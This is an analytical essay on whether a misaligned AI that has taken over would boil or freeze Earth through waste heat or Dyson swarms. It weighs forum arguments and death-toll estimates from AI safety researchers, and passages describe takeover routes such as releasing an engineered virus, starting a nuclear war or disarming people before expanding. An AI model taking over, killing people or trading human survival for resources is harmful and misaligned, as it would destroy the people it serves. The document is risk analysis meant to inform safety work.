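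This arrangement is unlucky but plausible, because most of the planets orbit close to that plane. A belt of the same width in the plane of Mercury's orbit, tilted by 7 degrees, would block some of Earth's sunlight for about two weeks twice a year.

Earth would also freeze if the AI stored the captured energy or sent it elsewhere. Taking Jupiter apart, for example, would require at least 170 years of the Sun's entire output, and that energy would become gravitational potential energy in the scattered pieces rather than heat. If the machines were 50% efficient and radiated the other half of the energy evenly, Earth's average temperature would fall to about −40 °C. The AI could also use much of the energy to power lasers that push probes towards other stars.

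Removing gas from the Sun, as SC2_Alexandros proposes, would freeze Earth much more slowly. Taking away half the Sun's mass would cut its brightness to about one-eleventh and make it last almost six times as long, but lifting that much gas out of the Sun's gravity would take more energy than the Sun now emits in ten million years, so many other threats would be more urgent for people alive at the time of an AI takeover.

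### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

An AI using the Sun's full output to run today's chips might put its swarm farther out than Mercury. A complete sphere at Mercury's distance would have to be at about 360 °C to radiate that much heat. To stay at 60 °C, the sphere would need a radius 1.4 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would put Earth inside it.

People would still have normal daylight, but the inner side of the sphere would also radiate infrared at Earth from every direction. At 60 °C it would add about 700 W/m², far more than the 20 to 60 W/m² that would probably start a runaway greenhouse. A swarm covering a tenth of that sphere would add about 35 W/m², and a complete sphere at Jupiter's distance would add about 50 W/m². This is the only way an AI might boil the oceans without power stations on Earth.

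The AI could prevent this with panels that radiated mostly from their outer sides, though the panels would run hotter. It would have a selfish reason to do so only if it still had something on Earth worth protecting.

The table gives the infrared averaged over Earth's surface, like the other heat fluxes.

| Swarm | Sunlight on Earth | Infrared from the swarm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, inside Earth's orbit | None | 340 W/m² | Dark, a few degrees above freezing |
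| Complete, inside Earth's orbit, half the energy stored | None | 170 W/m² | Dark, about −40 °C |
| Narrow belt in the plane of Earth's orbit | None | About 3 W/m² | Dark and frozen |
| A tenth of a sphere at 1.4 times Earth's distance | Normal | 35 W/m² | Lethal heat, perhaps a runaway greenhouse |
| Complete, at 1.4 times Earth's distance | Normal | 700 W/m² | Runaway greenhouse |

### How fast a sunless Earth would cool

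If Earth lost its sunlight and received no infrared in its place, the land would cool much faster than the ocean, because air and soil store little heat. This estimate comes from rough calculations of how much heat the air, sea and ground hold and how fast they would lose it.

| Time without sunlight | State of the planet |
|---|---|
| About a week | Air far from the sea averages below freezing |
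| About three weeks | It averages around −18 °C |
| 1 to 15 years | Ice spreads over most of the sea |
| A century after that | The sea ice is about 100 metres thick |
| Several centuries | The air begins to turn liquid |
| Around 100,000 years | Most of the ocean has frozen to the bottom |

The sea would take a year to freeze over if only its top 100 metres cooled, and about fifteen years if cold water kept sinking and warmer water rose to replace it. Until then, coasts would stay much milder than inland areas. Once the ice was thick, it would insulate the water below. The sea would take longer to freeze if waste heat had already warmed it.

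As under a sunshade, hunger would kill most people well before the cold became extreme everywhere. Survivors would have to grow food under lamps, which would take roughly 10 kilowatts per person by the earlier estimate. Fossil-fuel and nuclear power stations now generate about two-thirds of the world's electricity, enough to light crops for around 200 million people. But nearly all the lamps and indoor farms would have to exist already, and the mines, pipelines and railways that supply the power stations would have to work in the cold. Volcanic regions would have the advantage of geothermal power. Iceland's plants generate about 0.75 gigawatts, which could light crops for 75,000 people.

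Cold would be easier to live with than a moist greenhouse. Heat from the lamps would warm the shelters instead of adding to the cooling load, and people would have hours or days to repair a power failure. Under a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit, with temperatures near freezing, people could work outdoors in ordinary winter clothes. On a fully sunless Earth, they could breathe the outside air for centuries if they warmed it first. Once the air began to turn liquid, they would need sealed, pressurised shelters and would have to collect air from the ground.

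## What sparing Earth would cost the AI

An AI could avoid both overheating and darkening Earth by limiting its industry there until it had enough machines in space, and by later leaving Earth its sunlight. It would give up very little compared with everything it could eventually reach. Most people who have argued about this accept that, but they disagree about whether a misaligned AI would give up even that much.

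Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI that doesn't care about people at all would take any resource worth more than the effort of taking it. His example is the biosphere, which he says holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day of sunlight delivers. He gives the figure from memory, but it is about right for land, where burning all living things would release roughly a week's worth of solar energy. An indifferent AI would burn them to get a few days ahead.

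Soares compares people to farm animals. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and people keep the remaining ones because they enjoy having them. Cows survive partly because nobody can yet rearrange their atoms into something more useful, but Soares expects an AI to be able to do that with people. The AI might also expect people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to build another that could threaten it. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter answered that guarding each person with several superintelligent AIs would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

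### Days, months or years

Christiano, replying under the post, thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he wanted Soares to quantify the AI's motive for killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would add only between a trillionth and a billionth to the AI's resources, mostly by saving time. He guessed that slowing down enough to keep Earth liveable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

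Eli Tyre, in *Eli's shortform feed*, asked what model lay behind the talk of AIs boiling the oceans. The longest reply is probably by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He accepts that fusion could release enough heat. His median guess is that boiling the oceans would save the AI only several days, though he finds a few months plausible. He also expects the oceans to survive because human preferences would probably carry some weight even after an AI takeover, and because better ways of negotiating and making binding commitments should have ended the conflicts in which a few days might matter by the time anyone could boil the oceans.

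Neither of them shows a calculation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose the AI kept its heat on Earth to 2,000 TW, which would limit the warming to about 3 °C, instead of building up to the 10,000 to 31,000 TW at which a runaway greenhouse probably begins. Its industry on Earth would be 5 to 16 times smaller, so it could send that much less equipment into space. Industry in space would then need two to four extra doublings to catch up, a delay of at most two to four years if it doubled every year, or two to four months if it doubled every month. Solar panels at sea would shorten the delay, because they could power many more machines with hardly any warming.

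If industry doubled every year everywhere, an AI that left Earth almost untouched and sent a single factory to the Moon would reach 8,000 TW about 21 years later than one that built its industry on Earth.

### How much a delay costs

Delay matters to an ambitious AI because parts of the universe keep slipping out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing the point beyond which nothing launched from here could catch them, even at the speed of light. That point now lies 16.5 billion light years away, and about 20 billion galaxies are closer than that. The distance shrinks by about one light year each year. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the share lost each year is

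3 × 1/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1/(5.5 billion)

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. The share is much the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. The table uses his rounded share and the lower end of his estimate of 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
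| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 550 million |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 17 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 200 billion |
| 21 years | 1 in 240 million | 4 trillion |

Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but the added loss is small. The Sun uses only about one part in 70 billion of its potential fusion energy each year.

A month's delay falls within Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth. Ord, writing about human civilisation, sees no cause to rush, because a year's delay would be worth it if it made spacecraft faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by even one part in 5 billion. A patient AI should likewise care more about the quality of its probes than about a few days, although a hot Earth full of computers might help it design better probes.

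These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, galaxies might not move out of reach in this way, and the AI would lose even less by waiting.

### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers people who expect AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it in a Dyson swarm would give up that share of the light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault could easily afford to spend $77 on something, but would do so only if he wanted to. Arnault also couldn't afford everything that costs $77,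 because he would run out of money before he had bought three billion such things.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could trade for the sunlight. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law doesn't guarantee that people could make anything with Earth's sunlight that an AI would value more than what it could make with the same light itself. Europeans could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, and people sent horses to the glue factory when the animals' work was no longer worth their hay.

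His figure for the energy the AI would give up is too low for a swarm of orbiting collectors, because sunlight reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, not from a single point. Collectors at Mercury's distance would have to turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun, which would lose about 0.0014% of the Sun's output. Leaving their whole path empty would lose 0.7%. Lighting Earth with lamps would take less energy, roughly a billionth of the Sun's output.

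But even the whole Sun is worth very little to an AI that can reach 10²¹ stars. At Ord's rate, the AI loses more than 6,000 stars every second it waits, so it would lose less by giving up the Sun than by waiting a thousandth of a second. The AI would lose far more by sparing Earth from heat than by leaving it sunlight, because limiting the heat could slow the AI's expansion by days or years. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for heat than for the sunlight he wrote about.

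Soares is right that an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources, but this leaves open whether the AI would be indifferent. He acknowledges that he meant his post as a basic answer about AIs that don't care, and he treats caring as a separate question. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

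### Caring a little

Christiano thinks the crux is whether an AI would have any preference about human survival. If sparing people takes so few of its resources, even a very weak preference for or against their survival would settle the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more to preserve the environment, help aliens or even treat fictional characters well. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it.

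Soares replied that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but that it would probably replace us with a version it liked better. He suggested that people who decided to preserve nature might also end the suffering of wild animals, leaving something very different from the nature they started with.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) argues that an AI's slight concern for humans could be enough to save most of them. A commenter on the forum version thought this confused caring slightly about people with giving them a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise always prefer another galaxy of something else.

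One of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, which at Ord's rate it would lose by waiting about 20 minutes. It would accept a month's delay to spare everyone only if it valued each person at more than two stars, or more than 200 if the higher estimate of the number of stars is right.

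Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it became. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter thought this reluctance came only from the human inability to feel the size of large numbers, which a superintelligence probably wouldn't share.

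Greenblatt's example looks more like respect for people who already exist than a miscalculation, and an AI trained on human writing might learn similar respect. But respect has limits even among humans. One commenter described a planet of conscious beings whose morality requires them to build a machine that will turn them and their children into paperclips. Many people would want to stop them by force. An AI that respected us as humans respect each other might still overrule us about what happens to our planet. It is also unclear whether an AI misaligned enough to seize power would retain such respect.

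### Trade and caution

Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness. He later put the chance at about 35% that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, enough to cover a delay of about six months. He put the chance at about 75% that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided that it took such deals seriously and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, compared with 35% for someone who rejects the argument from trade.

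People on Earth would have little to offer the AI, so it would have to trade with someone else. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something it wanted if humans were still alive. Greenblatt also counts acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each expects the other to reason in the same way. For example, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its AI might use some of its resources for things other AIs value, in the hope that those AIs would spare their makers.

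Christiano also argues that a powerful civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a slight selfish reason to leave people alive.

Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he says one form of the acausal argument has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Another commenter said that relying on helpful aliens amounts to giving up. A more specific objection is that buyers would want different things. Some might pay for free humans on a living planet, while others might prefer a zoo, or frozen copies unchanged since the takeover. The AI could satisfy many of them by scanning people's brains and storing the data.

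This objection is especially serious for Earth's climate because, as Greenblatt himself writes, a very small motive to keep people alive wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from boiling the oceans. It could instead put people in shelters or run their scanned brains on a computer. He thinks scanning might take a trillionth of the AI's resources and preserving Earth less than a billionth, with shelters somewhere in between. He also thinks shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and preserving Earth would delay it by less than three years, probably less than one.

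Equipping shelters would certainly take only a small share of the AI's resources. Lighting crops for everyone would take only 1% of the power use that would make most inhabited regions lethal, and an industry of that size, doubling every year, would grow by that much in about five days. Moving eight billion people into the shelters would probably take longer, particularly if they resisted. An AI could therefore make Earth uninhabitable without killing most people, and if it cared about them only slightly, it might choose this as the way to keep them alive that uses the fewest resources.

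### Rivals and impatience

Christiano thinks an indifferent AI's use of resources is less likely to kill people than any of three other causes, of which he considers war between AIs the most likely. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share of the total.

Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to spare Earth, it will be half the size of its rival and will get a third of the universe instead of half. It will lose a third of its share, which is 20 billion times as much as an AI without rivals would lose from the same pause. Even a two-day pause would reduce its share by more than 2%.

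Competition is therefore the clearest reason for an AI to let Earth overheat, even if it would rather not. Competing AIs would have a strong incentive to agree on a joint pause, since they would lose almost nothing by it, and Greenblatt assumes in his reply to Tyre that they would do so. Soares also doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, but only because he expects one AI to win quickly.

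Christiano's second reason is that a fairly weak AI might kill many people in order to take over. It might carry out threats to make others back down, or have no other way to ensure that people were not a danger to it. His third reason is that an AI might want something other than to maximise its resources. It could dislike people, or it could want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, even if energy were easier to get elsewhere.

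Greenblatt also considers impatience. He thinks a slight concern for people might not be enough if a month's delay would lose the AI more than a millionth of what it valued. An AI would reach this level if it valued each year just 0.0012% less than the one before. If it valued each year 5% less, a month's delay would lose it one part in 230. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would gain less from a takeover, which might be long and difficult, and would be more willing to make deals with people instead.

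### Estimates of the death toll

Several people have estimated how many humans would die if misaligned AI took over. The second and third estimates in the table come from a commenter who is probably Greenblatt. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* gives a much higher figure in response to Greenblatt's 2025 post.

| Who | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% chance of billions of deaths |
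| Commenter under Soares's post | 50% chance that over 99% of people die, 33% chance that everyone does |
| The same commenter, later | 40% chance that over half die, 20% chance that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About half of all people die on average, 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die on average |

Levin's figure is higher partly because he expects some AIs not to weigh gains against losses at all. For instance, a surprising result in physics might upset an AI's whole understanding of the world and lead it to kill people even at great risk to itself. Soares remains more pessimistic than Greenblatt. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, Greenberg asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all, and he said it would if anyone built it soon with anything like modern methods.

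Greenblatt's estimate is the most useful here because he separates the causes of death. He thinks an AI would probably have a small motive to keep people alive, which would usually be enough. He still put the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity at about 25%, and the chance that it would kill everyone at 15%. In a later comment he raised the chance that it would kill more than half of all people to about 35%. He calls the original post "pretty low-effort notes", so the exact numbers don't mean much.

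Industrial expansion here includes burning the biosphere for energy, taking Earth apart and killing people who get in the way, as well as producing heat, so on Greenblatt's figures the chance of mass death from heat must be lower than 25 to 35%. But his figures are for deaths, and Earth could become uninhabitable while people lived on in shelters.

### Whether anyone would be left to overheat

Heat would become deadly only once the AI's energy use reached about 200 times humanity's present level. The AI has to win power before then, and that struggle may kill more people than the heat would. A commenter under Greenblatt's post argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without us, because people might otherwise launch missiles at it or build a competing AI. Another commenter expected an AI to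 start a nuclear war.

Greenblatt is less sure that a takeover would kill so many. Human coups are often bloodless, and mass killing can provoke resistance that a slower takeover would avoid. He guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Other commenters objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule, which an AI wouldn't need. That objection seems right, but it removes only one of the reasons for restraint.

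If a virus killed nearly everyone first, the later warming would affect only the survivors and other species. Heat would be the main cause of death only if the AI were powerful enough not to need to kill people, didn't care enough to save them, and left them enough farmland to live on until the heat arrived. Soares's own argument makes this combination less likely, because he expects the AI to get rid of people early, before they can build a rival.

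The AI also could not hide the build-up. Energy use would have to double 6.7 times to rise from twice humanity's present level to the 4,000 TW that would warm Earth by 6 °C.

| Doubling time | Time from twice present energy use to 4,000 TW |
|---|---|
| 5 years (15% growth a year) | 33 years |
| 1 year | 6.7 years |
| 1 month | 6.7 months |
| 12 hours | 3.4 days |

If people had already lost control to the AI, seeing the power stations go up would only give them time to move to cooler places. This warning would be much more useful if the build-up began while companies and governments still owned the machines and could refuse to build more. An AI that expected such resistance would have a reason to disarm or kill people before it expanded, in which case most of the deaths would again come before the heat.

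Commenters disagree widely about how fast an AI could grow. One commenter under Soares's post expects superintelligence less than six months after AI fully automates research, and technologies such as nanomachines perhaps a year after that, or possibly only a month. Another thinks obstacles such as shortages of energy, materials and robots would make growth within hours or days nearly impossible.

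Only machines that doubled in a matter of hours would leave people almost no time to react. But with growth that fast, the AI would also lose very little by sparing Earth. With a doubling time of 12 hours, the two to four extra doublings needed to keep warming to about 3 °C would take one or two days, and the AI would lose about a trillionth of the galaxies it could reach.
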